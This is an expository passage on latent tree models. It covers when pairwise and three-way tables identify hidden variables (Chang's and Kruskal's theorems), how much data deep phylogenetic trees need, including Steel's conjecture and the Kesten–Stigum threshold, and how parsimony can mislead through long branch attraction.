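Accounts A and B give the same probabilities for every pair of tests. In both, for example, 42% of patients are positive on test 1 and 19.2% are positive on tests 1 and 2. The correlation between each test and the illness is also the same. But for a patient who is positive only on test 1, the probability of illness is 6% under account A and 26% under account B.

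This happens because the model has seven unknowns, the share of ill patients and two probabilities for each test, but the pairwise tables supply only six independent numbers. These are the overall positive rate of each test and the covariance of each pair. *An algebraic analysis of the two state Markov model on tripod trees* (Klaere and Liebscher, 2010) gives a formula for all seven unknowns that also requires the three-way covariance, the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means. In the example, 10.6% of patients are positive on all three tests under account A and 9.3% under account B. Pairs suffice in some restricted models. For example, if the two hidden states are equally common and both kinds of test error are equally likely, the three-way covariance is always zero, so it adds no information.

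### Chang's theorem

Chang (1996), in *Full reconstruction of Markov-models on evolutionary trees*, proved that the joint distributions of three leaves at a time determine all the transition matrices of a general Markov model and the distribution at every hidden node, up to the names of the hidden states. The model must meet Steel's conditions for recovering the topology, and every hidden node must have at least three neighbours. Since the conditions on the probabilities fail only on a set of measure zero, general Markov models are generically identifiable. The proof that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true probabilities also relies on this theorem.

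The proof reduces to one hidden variable with three leaves, and the calculation is short. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> be the transition matrices from the hidden variable to leaves 1 and 2, with one row for each hidden state. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix of the hidden states' probabilities. The joint table of leaves 1 and 2 is then

$$F = M_1^{T} D M_2,$$

where the *T* means that rows and columns trade places. Like any two-way table, *F* alone doesn't determine these factors.

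Now count only the cases in which leaf 3 takes one particular value. This multiplies each hidden state's contribution by the probability of that value in that state. With these probabilities in a diagonal matrix *C*, the restricted table is

$$F_+ = M_1^{T} D C M_2.$$

Multiplying by the inverse of *F* cancels both *M*<sub>2</sub> and *D*:

$$F_+ F^{-1} = M_1^{T} C \,(M_1^{T})^{-1}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The equation means that the eigenvectors of *F*<sub>+</sub>*F*<sup>−1</sup> are the rows of *M*<sub>1</sub>, which are the distributions of leaf 1 given each hidden state. The eigenvalues are the corresponding probabilities for leaf 3. The left side of the equation comes entirely from the observed distribution.

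### The calculation with numbers

Suppose account A is true, but an observer has only the test results. With positive results listed first, test 1 in the rows and test 2 in the columns, the full table and the table for patients who are positive on test 3 are

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.192 & 0.228 \\ 0.128 & 0.452 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1056 & 0.0444 \\ 0.0224 & 0.0476 \end{pmatrix}.$$

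The product is

$$F_+F^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & -0.27 \\ 0.07 & 0.07 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve λ<sup>2</sup> − 0.8λ + 0.07 = 0, so they are 0.7 and 0.1. These are the probabilities that test 3 is positive in the two hidden states. The eigenvector for 0.7 is any multiple of (9, 1). Scaling it to sum to one gives (0.9, 0.1), so test 1 is positive with probability 0.9 in this state. The scaled eigenvector for 0.1 is (0.3, 0.7), so test 1 is positive with probability 0.3 in the other state. Swapping the roles of tests 1 and 2 gives 0.8 and 0.2 for test 2, and each value belongs to the state with the same eigenvalue. The overall positive rate of test 1 is 0.42, so the first state's share π satisfies 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.42, which gives π = 0.2.

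Telling which state is the illness requires a further assumption, such as that ill patients test positive more often. Chang makes a similar assumption for larger sets of states. In Roch's example, the largest entry in each column of every transition matrix is on the diagonal, so a descendant is more likely to carry a C if its ancestor carried a C than if the ancestor carried any other letter.

Some questions don't depend on the names of the hidden states. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) describes how researchers use the same calculation to estimate a treatment's effect when a hidden variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. The estimate averages over the hidden states, so their names don't affect it. If the treatment itself is hidden, the names matter, because researchers need to know which state means "treated".

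### More states and larger trees

With three or more hidden states, two eigenvalues can be equal. Suppose leaf 3 carries a G equally often whether its ancestor carried an A or a T. These two ancestral states then have the same eigenvalue in the table restricted to G, so any weighted sum of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. Chang fixes this by adding up the restricted tables for all four letters with random weights. The eigenvalues then differ with probability 1, unless the two states have the same distribution at leaf 3. *Estimating multivariate latent-structure models* (2016) avoids the random weights by fitting one set of eigenvectors to several matrices at once.

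In a larger tree, any hidden node with three neighbours has leaves in at least three directions. The paths to these leaves can stand in for edges, since each path has a transition matrix of its own. This gives the matrix *P*<sup>aw</sup> from a leaf *a* to a hidden node *w*. Doing the same for a neighbouring hidden node *w*′, further from *a*, gives the matrix of the inner edge:

$$P^{ww'} = (P^{aw})^{-1} P^{aw'}.$$

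The states of *w* must have the same names on every edge, or the recovered edges won't fit together. Mossel and Roch considered Chang's assumption about the matrices too strong, and showed that one can name the states arbitrarily as long as neighbouring edges agree. Using one reference leaf for every edge would ensure agreement, but errors build up along long paths, so they cut the tree into pieces, each with its own reference leaf nearby, and join the pieces afterwards. If the topology is known, the method runs in polynomial time and produces a leaf distribution as close to the true one as desired, provided that no determinant is too close to 0 and no state is too rare.

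### Kruskal's condition

The eigenvector calculation requires two leaves with invertible matrices. Joseph Kruskal proved a more general theorem in 1977, motivated by models of hidden classes in psychology. It applies to a hidden variable with *r* states and three observed variables, which may have different numbers of states.

The theorem relies on a strict measure of how well an observed variable distinguishes the hidden states. The Kruskal rank of a transition matrix is the largest number *I* such that any *I* of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.7) has ordinary rank 2, but its Kruskal rank is only 1 because two of its rows are equal. If all the hidden states have positive probability and

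$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

the joint table determines the hidden states' probabilities and all three matrices, up to renaming.

The three medical tests just meet the condition, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 + 2. With four hidden states, the sum must reach 10. Two four-state leaves can contribute 4 each, leaving 2 for the third. A yes-or-no variable can contribute 2 if no two hidden states give it the same distribution. The eigenvector calculation already covers these cases.

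The theorem also covers two three-state leaves and one four-state leaf with Kruskal ranks 3, 3 and 4. The ranks again sum to 10, but no table of two leaves has rank 4, so none can be inverted as before. In *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, Rhodes (2009) handles such cases by multiplying the three-way table by matrices that remove some of the hidden states. He applies the eigenvector argument to what remains, then recovers the other states step by step. He notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be identifiable.

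### Turning many variables into three

Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to models with any number of observed variables by sorting the variables into three groups and treating each group as a single variable. For example, a model might have eight hidden classes and seven yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent given the class. Splitting the questions into groups of three, three and one gives three variables with 8, 8 and 2 possible values. For typical parameters the Kruskal ranks are also 8, 8 and 2, and their sum is 18, the minimum the theorem requires for eight classes.

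For *r* hidden states, 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *r*⌉ + 1 yes-or-no variables are enough for generic identifiability, where the brackets mean rounding up. Goodman's model, with three hidden states and four variables, is one variable short. For eight hidden states, the formula gives seven variables, which is close to the minimum, since counting unknowns shows that at least six are necessary.

The probabilities for a group are products of the probabilities for its members, so they make up only a small part of all possible tables. That part could have fallen entirely within the exceptional set where Kruskal's theorem doesn't apply, so Allman and colleagues had to rule this out for each kind of model. The parameters at which the theorem's condition fails satisfy polynomial equations, so finding one parameter setting where the condition holds is enough to show that it holds everywhere except on a set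 of measure zero.

A hidden Markov model is a latent tree whose hidden variables form a chain, with one observation attached to each and the same transition probabilities at every step. Given the hidden state at the middle of a stretch, the observations before it, at it and after it are independent, so they can serve as the three groups. For *r* hidden states and κ possible observations, Allman and colleagues prove that 2*k* + 1 consecutive observations suffice if

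$$\binom{k + \kappa - 1}{\kappa - 1} \ge r.$$

With ten hidden states and the four letters of DNA, *k* = 2 satisfies this condition, so the joint distribution of five consecutive letters determines the model. An earlier bound required 2*r* − 1 observations, which is 19 letters here.

The same approach gave the first identifiability proof for a model of networks in which each node belongs to a hidden group and the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Allman and colleagues handle continuous variables by dividing their range into intervals. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) applies Kruskal's theorem to groups of observed variables in models where hidden variables can influence one another, and later work has applied the theorem to grammars.

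### Where recovery fails or becomes unstable

If test 1 in the medical example has nothing to do with the illness, both rows of its transition matrix are equal, so *F* has no inverse. This is the two-leaf problem again, and Klaere and Liebscher confirm that infinitely many parameter settings fit.

With three or more hidden states, recovery can fail for some states and succeed for others. Suppose tests 1 and 2 distinguish three states fully, but test 3 has the same distribution in the second and third states. The Kruskal rank of test 3 is then 1, so the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, one less than the theorem requires. The first state still has its own eigenvalue, so the calculation recovers that state. The other two share an eigenvalue for any choice of weights, so one can find their combined contribution to the table of tests 1 and 2 but not divide it between them.

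Estimates near such points are unreliable, here because the calculation divides by the determinant of *F*. That determinant is 0.0576 in the example, but it would be 0.0038 if test 2 were weaker, positive for 52% of ill patients and 48% of healthy ones. With 10,000 patients, the top-left entry of *F*<sub>+</sub> has a typical sampling error of about 0.003. This error alone shifts the top-left entry of *F*<sub>+</sub>*F*<sup>−1</sup> by about 0.02 with the original test 2 and by about 0.2 with the weaker one.

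Klaere and Liebscher show that a small change in the data can make recovery fail. From a table corresponding to 27 observations of three yes-or-no variables, their formula recovers a valid model in which one hidden state has probability 0.31. Changing one observation from 011 to 001 makes the formula return −0.19 for that probability. The covariance between the second and third variables was only about 0.01, and the change made it negative. They also show that no two-state hidden variable can account for three observed variables if the correlation between two of them is positive for one value of the third and negative for the other.

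Maximum likelihood never returns a negative probability, but weak dependence causes other problems for it. Zwiernik reports that the numerical methods become unstable and that quite different parameter values can fit almost equally well. The best fit also often lies at the edge of the allowed range, where the hidden variables may no longer have a natural interpretation.

### When the number of hidden states is unknown

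Chang's and Kruskal's theorems both assume that the number of hidden states is known. Guo and colleagues point out that if Kruskal's condition holds for a model with *r* states, no model with fewer states can produce the same table, though models with more states always can. A model with three hidden states and three yes-or-no tests has 11 unknowns, but the joint table has only seven independent numbers. Infinitely many three-state models therefore fit the medical example, including some in which the illness has two forms with different test results.

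*Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models* (Kwon and Mbakop, 2019) describes a condition under which the data determine the number of hidden states. Each hidden state adds a rank-one table to the joint table of two observed variables, so the rank of the joint table can't exceed the number of states. The rank equals the number of states if, for each of the two variables, the distributions given the different states are linearly independent. Without this condition, the rank is only a lower bound. For example, the joint table of two yes-or-no tests has rank at most two, so it can't reveal a third state.

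Estimating the rank from a sample is difficult because sampling noise nearly always gives a table the highest possible rank. Kwon and Mbakop use the table's singular values, which are nonnegative numbers computed from its entries. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank, and an error in the table changes each singular value by at most the size of the error. They therefore count the singular values above a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows, and prove that this count converges to the true rank.

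Rare states are the hardest to detect. In one example, where different hidden states never produce overlapping observations, the singular values equal the states' probabilities, so a state that covers 1% of the cases goes undetected until the error falls below about 0.01. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025), which studies differences between firms' production functions, uses a related rank test and treats the result as a lower bound.

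Another common approach is to fit models of several sizes and compare them by the Bayesian information criterion, which is a measure of fit minus a penalty for each parameter. Zwiernik warns that the usual justification for this penalty does not hold when dependence is weak, and that the selected model may then be too small.

Allowing too many states has a cost as well. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) studies mixtures such as a sum of bell curves with unknown centres. When one fits *m* components and the truth is close to a mixture of only *m*<sub>0</sub>, the worst-case error shrinks like

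$$n^{-1/(4(m - m_0) + 2)}$$

for *n* observations. With the right number of components, a tenfold gain in precision takes 100 times as much data. With one component too many it takes a million times as much, and with two too many, ten billion times. For any single fixed mixture, some estimators eventually improve at the usual rate of *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, but how soon they do so depends on the mixture. These results also assume that the components and some of their derivatives are linearly independent. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) notes that bell curves with different centres meet this requirement, but that it fails once their widths may differ too.

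## How much data a deep tree needs

With unlimited data, the pairwise tables of the leaves determine the topology of a latent tree. But a biologist might have a gene of a thousand letters, in which each position is one observation of all the species. Most of the theory is about how fast the sample complexity grows with the number of leaves, *n*. Sample complexity here means the number of observations, *k*, needed to recover the topology with, say, 95% probability.

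The sharpest results are for the two-state symmetric model, which phylogeneticists call the Cavender–Farris–Neyman model. The root is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each edge flips the state with probability ε below one half. The correlation along an edge is θ = 1 − 2ε.

### The fewest observations any method could use

In *A Few Logs Suffice to Build Almost All Trees (I)*, Erdős, Steel and colleagues (1999) derive a lower bound on the number of observations by comparing the number of possible trees with the number of possible data sets. Each inner node of a binary tree has three neighbours, and there are (2n − 5) × (2n − 7) × … × 3 × 1 such trees with *n* labelled leaves. If each leaf has two possible states, *k* observations amount to *nk* bits, so there are 2<sup>nk</sup> possible data sets. A method that returns one tree for each data set can recover every tree only if there are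 at least as many data sets as trees. Erdős and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for methods that use random choices, provided they succeed with probability above one half on every tree.

Taking logarithms shows that *k* must be at least about log<sub>2</sub>(2n/e), where e is about 2.718. That is 10 observations for a thousand leaves and 20 for a million. Some methods need far more than this minimum. Maximum compatibility, for example, chooses the tree whose splits exactly match the largest number of observations. Every inner edge must therefore appear as a split in at least one observation, and Erdős and colleagues show that for large *n* this takes more than (n − 3) log(n − 3) − (n − 3) observations. For a thousand leaves, the formula gives about 5,900.

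### Very short and very long edges

The count ignores the strength of the edges, which can raise the amount of data needed without limit even in a tiny tree. Roch (2018), in *Hands-on introduction to sequence-length requirements in phylogenetics*, studies three species, A, B and C, that are equally far from the root. A and B share an ancestor M below the root, and the task is to discover that they are the closest pair. The obvious method is to pick the two species that agree most often.

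Suppose the state changes with probability 10% on the edges from M to A and from M to B, and with probability 2.5% on the edge from the root to M. The correlation between A and B is then 0.64, and the correlation of either with C is 0.578. It takes about 860 observations for this gap of 0.062 to be twice its typical sampling error. If the change probability on the edge above M is only 1.25%, the gap halves and the required number rises to about 3,100. If that probability stays at 2.5% but rises to 30% on each edge below M, all the correlations shrink, the gap falls to 0.016, and the required number is about 28,000.

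A short inner edge leaves little difference between the competing trees. Long outer edges hide whatever difference there is. Roch shows that as the inner edge shrinks to length *f*, the cost of the obvious method grows like 1/f<sup>2</sup>, and that no method can do better than this rate. His proof compares the data distributions of two trees that group the species differently. The evidence that one observation gives for one tree over the other is proportional to f<sup>2</sup>, so it takes about 1/f<sup>2</sup> observations to accumulate a fixed amount of evidence. (Methods can easily do worse. Roch constructs one that also converges to the right tree, but whose guarantee grows like 1/f<sup>4</sup>.)

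### Tree depth and short quartets

In a larger tree, the paths between leaves can be long even if every edge is of moderate length. Leaves that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes roughly 10,000 observations, so estimates of long distances are nearly useless. Erdős and colleagues therefore developed a method that doesn't use them.

Whether this works depends on how far the inner edges are from the nearest leaves. Erdős and colleagues define the depth of a tree by deleting an inner edge, which leaves two subtrees, and counting the edges in each from the cut end to the nearest leaf. The depth is the largest such count over all inner edges. A comb-shaped tree, in which a single leaf hangs from each node along a central path, has depth 1 however many leaves it has. A perfectly balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves has depth 9.

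Every inner edge has nearby leaves on all sides, at a distance that the depth limits. A short quartet is a set of four leaves that surrounds an edge in this way, and the splits of the short quartets determine the whole tree. The method, called dyadic closure, finds them without knowing the tree:

1. Choose a cutoff, and keep only the quartets in which every pair of leaves agrees more often than the cutoff requires.
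2. Find the split of each remaining quartet by comparing its three sums of distances.
3. Combine splits to infer others. For example, 12|34 and 12|35 together imply 12|45.
4. If two inferred splits contradict each other, the cutoff has let in unreliable quartets, so tighten it. If some quartets still have no split, loosen it. Otherwise the splits define a tree.

Let ε<sub>min</sub> and ε<sub>max</sub> be the smallest and largest change probabilities on any edge. Erdős and colleagues prove that the method recovers the tree with probability approaching 1 if

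$$k > \frac{c\,\log n}{\big(1-\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon_{\min}}\big)^2\,(1-2\varepsilon_{\max})^{4\,\text{depth}+6}}$$

for a fixed constant *c*. The first factor in the denominator is close to ε<sub>min</sub><sup>2</sup> when ε<sub>min</sub> is small, so it carries the cost of short edges. The second carries the cost of long edges, and the depth is in the exponent. With ε<sub>max</sub> = 0.2, the balanced tree with 1,024 leaves requires about 13 million times as much data as a comb with the same number of leaves. The formula gives an amount that is sufficient, though, and less may do.

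Most large trees are shallow. Erdős and colleagues considered trees drawn uniformly at random and trees grown by a simple model of speciation. In the speciation model, the depth is close to log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n* with high probability, which is 4.3 for a million leaves. For uniform trees, it is at most about twice that. The sample complexity for almost all trees is therefore at most a power of log *n*. Balanced trees are the hard case because their depth is about log<sub>2</sub> *n*, which turns the second factor into a power of *n*, roughly n<sup>3</sup> for ε<sub>max</sub> = 0.2.

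Methods that use every distance can need far more data than this. In *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference*, Roch and Sly (2018) cite a proof that neighbour joining sometimes requires a number of observations exponential in *n*. Short quartets, however, take a lot of computation to find. Jaffe and colleagues point out that finding them means searching all sets of four leaves, and a thousand leaves have about 41 billion such sets.

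### Steel's conjecture

The depth formula suggests that deep trees are always expensive. In 2001 Mike Steel conjectured that they are not, as long as every edge is strong enough. In the two-state symmetric model, he proposed, a number of observations proportional to log *n* is enough for any binary tree if the change probability on every edge stays below

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt8} \approx 14.6\%.$$

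At this value, 2(1 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> equals 1, where the first 2 is the number of children of each node and (1 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> is the square of the correlation along an edge. The product is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 when ε = 0.1 and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 when ε = 0.2.

Steel took this number from a problem in statistical physics and probability, that of estimating the root's state from a single observation of the leaves when the tree is already known. Each leaf *q* levels below the root has correlation θ<sup>q</sup> with it. If the root is +1, the sum of the 2<sup>q</sup> leaves is on average 2<sup>q</sup>θ<sup>q</sup>. If the leaves' errors were independent, the variance of the sum would be about 2<sup>q</sup>. The squared signal divided by the variance is then

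$$\frac{(2^q\theta^q)^2}{2^q} = (2\theta^2)^q.$$

Each level doubles the number of leaves and multiplies each leaf's squared correlation with the root by θ<sup>2</sup>. The signal survives if 2θ<sup>2</sup> is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, because the added leaves then don't make up for the weaker correlation. Even when the signal survives, it doesn't grow forever, because the leaves' errors aren't independent. When a state flips near the root, all the leaves below it tend to be wrong together.

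An exact calculation of the correlations with the root, with the errors' dependence included, gives the following.

| Levels | Leaves | One leaf, ε = 0.1 | Sum of leaves, ε = 0.1 | One leaf, ε = 0.2 | Sum of leaves, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.0060 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.00004 | 0.025 |

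With ε = 0.1, a single leaf carries almost no information about the root after twenty levels, but the sum of the million leaves at that depth is nearly as informative as the sum of the thousand leaves at ten levels. The sum's correlation with the root never falls below 0.66 at any depth. With ε = 0.2, the correlation is 0.025 at twenty levels and keeps falling as the tree gets deeper.

The edge strength at which 2θ<sup>2</sup> = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If every node has *b* children, the condition is bθ<sup>2</sup> = 1. For two-state symmetric trees, no estimate of the root has a better threshold than a weighted sum of the leaves. *Phase Transitions in Phylogeny* (Mossel, 2003) uses the bound that the leaves contain at most (2θ<sup>2</sup>)<sup>q</sup> bits of information about the root per observation. With ε = 0.2 and twenty levels, a million leaves therefore give at most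 0.0014 bits.

### Why strong edges make deep trees cheap

Mossel proved Steel's conjecture for balanced trees, in which all the leaves are equally many edges from the root. If 2(1 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> is above 1 on every edge and no edge is too short, a number of observations proportional to log *n* is enough, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. In the basic case, where all the edges are equally strong, it works like this:

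1. Estimate the correlations between pairs of leaves. The strong correlations are accurate enough to reveal the lowest few levels of the tree.
2. For each hidden node at the top of these levels, guess its state in every observation by a majority vote of the leaves below it.
3. Treat the guesses as a new set of leaves, and go back to step 1.

The guesses contain errors, but the errors are independent across nodes given the true states above. They act like one extra edge below each new leaf. This weakens all the correlations between different new leaves by the same factor, so the comparisons still work.

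Whether errors accumulate from one round to the next depends on which side of the threshold ε falls. Suppose the guesses in one round are only weakly correlated with the true states, and a node's state is then guessed by a majority vote among the eight nodes three levels below it. By Mossel's formula for majority votes, the vote multiplies the weak correlation by 1.12 when ε = 0.1, so the guesses improve until the correlation settles at a level that doesn't depend on the height of the tree. When ε = 0.2, the factor is 0.47, and a larger vote doesn't help because it spans more levels, which makes the loss greater too.

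With ε = 0.1, every round needs about as much data as the first, and the upper levels of a deep tree are no harder to recover than those of a shallow one. The probability of any error is at most 2n<sup>2</sup> exp(−ck), where the constant *c* depends on the edge strength. Making this bound small requires *k* proportional to log *n*, so going from a thousand leaves to a million about doubles the required *k*.

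Slightly informative guesses about ancestors' states, repeated over many observations, are enough to find the tree, even though with ε = 0.1 the state of a remote ancestor in any one observation always stays uncertain.

### Why weak edges make deep trees expensive

Mossel also proved that if 2(1 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> is below 1, some trees require a number of observations that grows as a power of *n*. The proof applies to any reconstruction method and considers a random balanced tree with equal edges.

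Suppose we already know every grouping in the tree except those in the top few levels, and only need to find how the known subtrees join. The data depend on the top of the tree only through the states at the roots of these subtrees, so the leaves carry no more information about the top than about those states. By the bound above, each subtree of height *h* gives at most (2θ<sup>2</sup>)<sup>h</sup> bits per observation, which is almost nothing for tall subtrees. The number of bits needed to specify the top of the tree doesn't shrink in the same way, so *k* must increase as the subtrees get taller.

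For ε = 0.2, the lower bound on *k* grows roughly like n<sup>0.47</sup>, apart from factors that grow more slowly, so going from a thousand leaves to a million multiplies it by about 26. Mossel shows that a power of *n* slightly above 1.9 is always enough for balanced trees at this edge strength. The required *k* therefore grows faster than logarithmically, but its rate could lie anywhere in the wide range between these bounds.

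### Beyond balanced trees

Real evolutionary trees are rarely balanced. Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch (2018), in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, proved the conjecture for binary trees of any shape, under the extra assumption that all edge lengths, measured as logarithms of the correlations, are multiples of some fixed Δ. The number of observations needed is still proportional to log *n*, but the constant grows like 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> as Δ shrinks, or like the inverse square of the shortest edge length if that is smaller than Δ. Roch and Sly think that removing the assumption would be a serious technical challenge.

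Because an unbalanced tree has no clear levels to work through one at a time, the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues builds many subtrees from local information. It keeps them disjoint so that the guesses at their roots have independent errors. When edges differ in strength, a simple majority vote over all the leaves can become no better than chance, even if every edge is above the threshold. Voting a few levels at a time avoids this without requiring the algorithm to know the edge strengths.

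Methods that use only pairwise distances also seemed unable to achieve logarithmic sample complexity, since they don't use the states of individual observations and so can't infer ancestors by voting. *Phase Transition in Distance-Based Phylogeny Reconstruction* (Roch, 2018) explains why. Suppose each estimated distance is accurate if it is short and arbitrary if it is long. Then two trees that agree in the lower half of their levels can give the same table of distances unless *k* is at least a power of *n*. Steel had offered $100 for settling whether distance methods could do better.

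Roch showed that they can. Each estimate of a long distance is poor on its own, but the estimates come from the same observations, so their errors are correlated. To find the distance between two hidden ancestors, his method averages over the many pairs of leaves below them, which implicitly estimates the ancestral states. It needs only log *n* observations, up to a constant factor, when all the edges are on the strong side of the Kesten–Stigum threshold and their lengths are multiples of a fixed length. The result also covers a much larger class of mutation processes, including those with unequal rates between letters, as long as the process is reversible and the same on every edge.

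With more than two states, the amount of data needed doesn't always change at the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2018), in *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches*, use a symmetric model in which each child copies its parent's state with some probability and otherwise draws a state at random. The threshold in this model is a copying probability of 0.71. They prove that for any copying probability above one half, log *n* observations suffice for balanced trees if the number of states is large enough. With thousands of states, two matching leaves probably both copied a common ancestor, since a coincidence is unlikely. An ancestor's state then survives if each node has, on average, more than one child that copies it, which with two children means a copying probability above one half.

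A sum of the leaves, even a weighted one, can't use such matches, so Mossel and colleagues use an estimator that checks for a branching pattern of leaves in the same state. This estimator also fails when the edges are weak enough. In general, once the edges are too weak for any method to estimate the root of a deep tree, the number of observations must grow as a power of *n*. For symmetric models, this is always the case when the copying probability is below one half, regardless of the number of states.

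### Maximum likelihood

Biologists mostly use maximum likelihood rather than the algorithms above, but for a long time the best bound on its sample complexity was exponential in the number of leaves, *n*. Roch and Sly reduced this to log *n* when all the edges are stronger than the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and to a power of *n* otherwise, again assuming that edge lengths are multiples of a fixed amount. For DNA under the Jukes–Cantor model, the threshold corresponds to a 22% chance that the letter changes along an edge.

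Maximum likelihood fails if any wrong tree fits the sample better than the true one. There are so many wrong trees that even a small chance for each could add up to near-certain failure. Roch and Sly prove that the more a tree differs from the true one, the easier it is to tell their data apart, so the very many trees that are far from the true one each have only a tiny chance of fitting the sample better.

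Finding the best-fitting tree is still NP-hard. Roch's *A Short Proof that Phylogenetic Tree Reconstruction by Maximum Likelihood is Hard* shows that even approximating the best log-likelihood within a constant ratio is NP-hard. The proof relates likelihood to parsimony, which picks the tree with the fewest changes of state and was already known to be hard to approximate.

These statements are about the worst possible data. Roch and Sly point out that when enough data come from a tree with strong edges, the fast algorithms recover the true tree with high probability, and it is then also the maximum-likelihood tree. So the hard cases are data sets that such a tree would rarely produce, which may help explain why heuristic searches work well in practice.

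Fitting the edges of a known tree is easier, but the likelihood can still have many peaks. Steel gave an example with four leaves and two observations in which several parameter settings tie for the maximum. Clancy, Lyu and Roch (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood*, explain why the usual method, which adjusts one edge at a time, tends to succeed anyway. If all the change probabilities are small and of similar size, and there are enough observations, the likelihood has a single peak in a region around the true values, and this region doesn't shrink as the tree grows. If the method starts close enough to the true values, it converges exponentially fast to an estimate whose error is proportional to 1/√k for a given tree.

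The bound on the number of observations sufficient to recover the tree grows exponentially with the length of the tree's longest path. For balanced trees, the bound is a power of *n*. For a comb, it is exponential in *n*, although combs have depth 1 and are the easiest trees for short-quartet methods, so the exponential growth probably comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. On the computational side, *Small Maximum Likelihood on Fixed Cavender-Farris-Neyman Trees* (2026) gives an approximation scheme for the maximum likelihood on a fixed tree, and limits on schemes whose running time grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks.

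### The lowest levels come first

If the edges are of similar strength, the lower levels of a hierarchy can be recovered from less data than the higher ones. In a balanced tree with ε = 0.2 and a thousand observations, each estimated correlation has a typical error of about 0.03. Sibling leaves have a correlation of 0.36, and leaves whose nearest common ancestor is two, three or four levels up have correlations of 0.13, 0.047 and 0.017. The pairs and groups of four are therefore easy to find, but the groups of eight are barely detectable, and a single correlation is too noisy to identify the groups of sixteen. Averaging over many pairs of leaves recovers somewhat higher levels, but below the Kesten–Stigum threshold each further level requires more observations than the last.

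With ε = 0.1, the correlation between individual leaves also becomes too weak to distinguish from noise at about the eighth level. By then, though, the lower levels are known well enough that voting gives usable guesses of the ancestors, and the reconstruction can continue from there without needing more data for each additional level.

A very short edge near the leaves can stay unresolved long after there are enough data to resolve longer edges higher up, so height isn't all that matters. But when the edges are uniformly weak, the broadest groupings are the ones in doubt. Roch and Sly cite several methods that return a partial tree, or a forest of separate subtrees, without specifying how the subtrees join at the top.

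## What goes wrong when the assumed tree model is false

The recovery theorems assume that the data came from the model class the analyst fits. Otherwise, the model is misspecified. Some misspecification is unavoidable, because no workable model captures everything about how DNA evolves. It can cause three problems. First, a method may converge on the wrong tree even though the observed distribution determines the right one. Second, a wider, more realistic model class may contain two different trees that give the same distribution. Third, the data may not have come from a single tree, in which case a program that always returns a tree can return only an approximation.

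### Long branch attraction

*Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) proves that parsimony, which picks the tree with the fewest changes of state, can become more and more likely to pick a wrong tree as data accumulate.

In one example, the true tree is the quartet 12|34 under the two-state symmetric model. The state changes with probability *P* on the long edges to leaves 1 and 3, and with a smaller probability *Q* on the other three edges. Only positions that divide the leaves two against two affect parsimony's choice of tree, because every other pattern needs the same number of changes on all three trees. If leaves 1 and 2 share one state and leaves 3 and 4 share the other, the position needs one change on 12|34 and two on either alternative. Parsimony therefore picks the tree whose split matches the most positions.

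With *P* = 0.3 and *Q* = 0.05, a thousand positions contain on average 41 that match 12|34, 79 that match 13|24 and 23 that match 14|23. The wrong tree wins because both long edges often change at the same position while the short edges don't. This coincidence alone accounts for 77 of the 79 positions. In general, parsimony converges on 13|24 when

$$P^2 > Q(1-Q),$$

which for *Q* = 0.05 means a *P* above 0.22. Biologists call this error long branch attraction, since the method joins the two long branches.

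The quartet test finds the correct split from the same data, so the error comes from parsimony. The long edges have correlation 0.4 and the short ones 0.9, so the test's products of correlations are 0.130 for the correct pairing, 12 and 34, and 0.105 for each of the others. Parsimony ranks the trees by the *sums* of the same correlations, which are 0.72 for 12 and 34, 0.87 for 13 and 24, and 0.65 for 14 and 23. It therefore chooses 13 and 24, whose sum is largest because it includes the strong correlation of 0.73 between the two short-edged leaves, 2 and 4.

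Felsenstein also worked through a case with three species and irreversible changes, where compatibility methods fail under exactly the same conditions as parsimony. He let readers decide whether the result is a warning or whether the conditions are so extreme that they vindicate parsimony. Rates of change do have to be quite unequal for parsimony to fail. Even when *P* is six times *Q*, parsimony fails only if *Q* is above about 0.027, so it still works if changes are rare enough.

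### Likelihood with too few parameters, or too many

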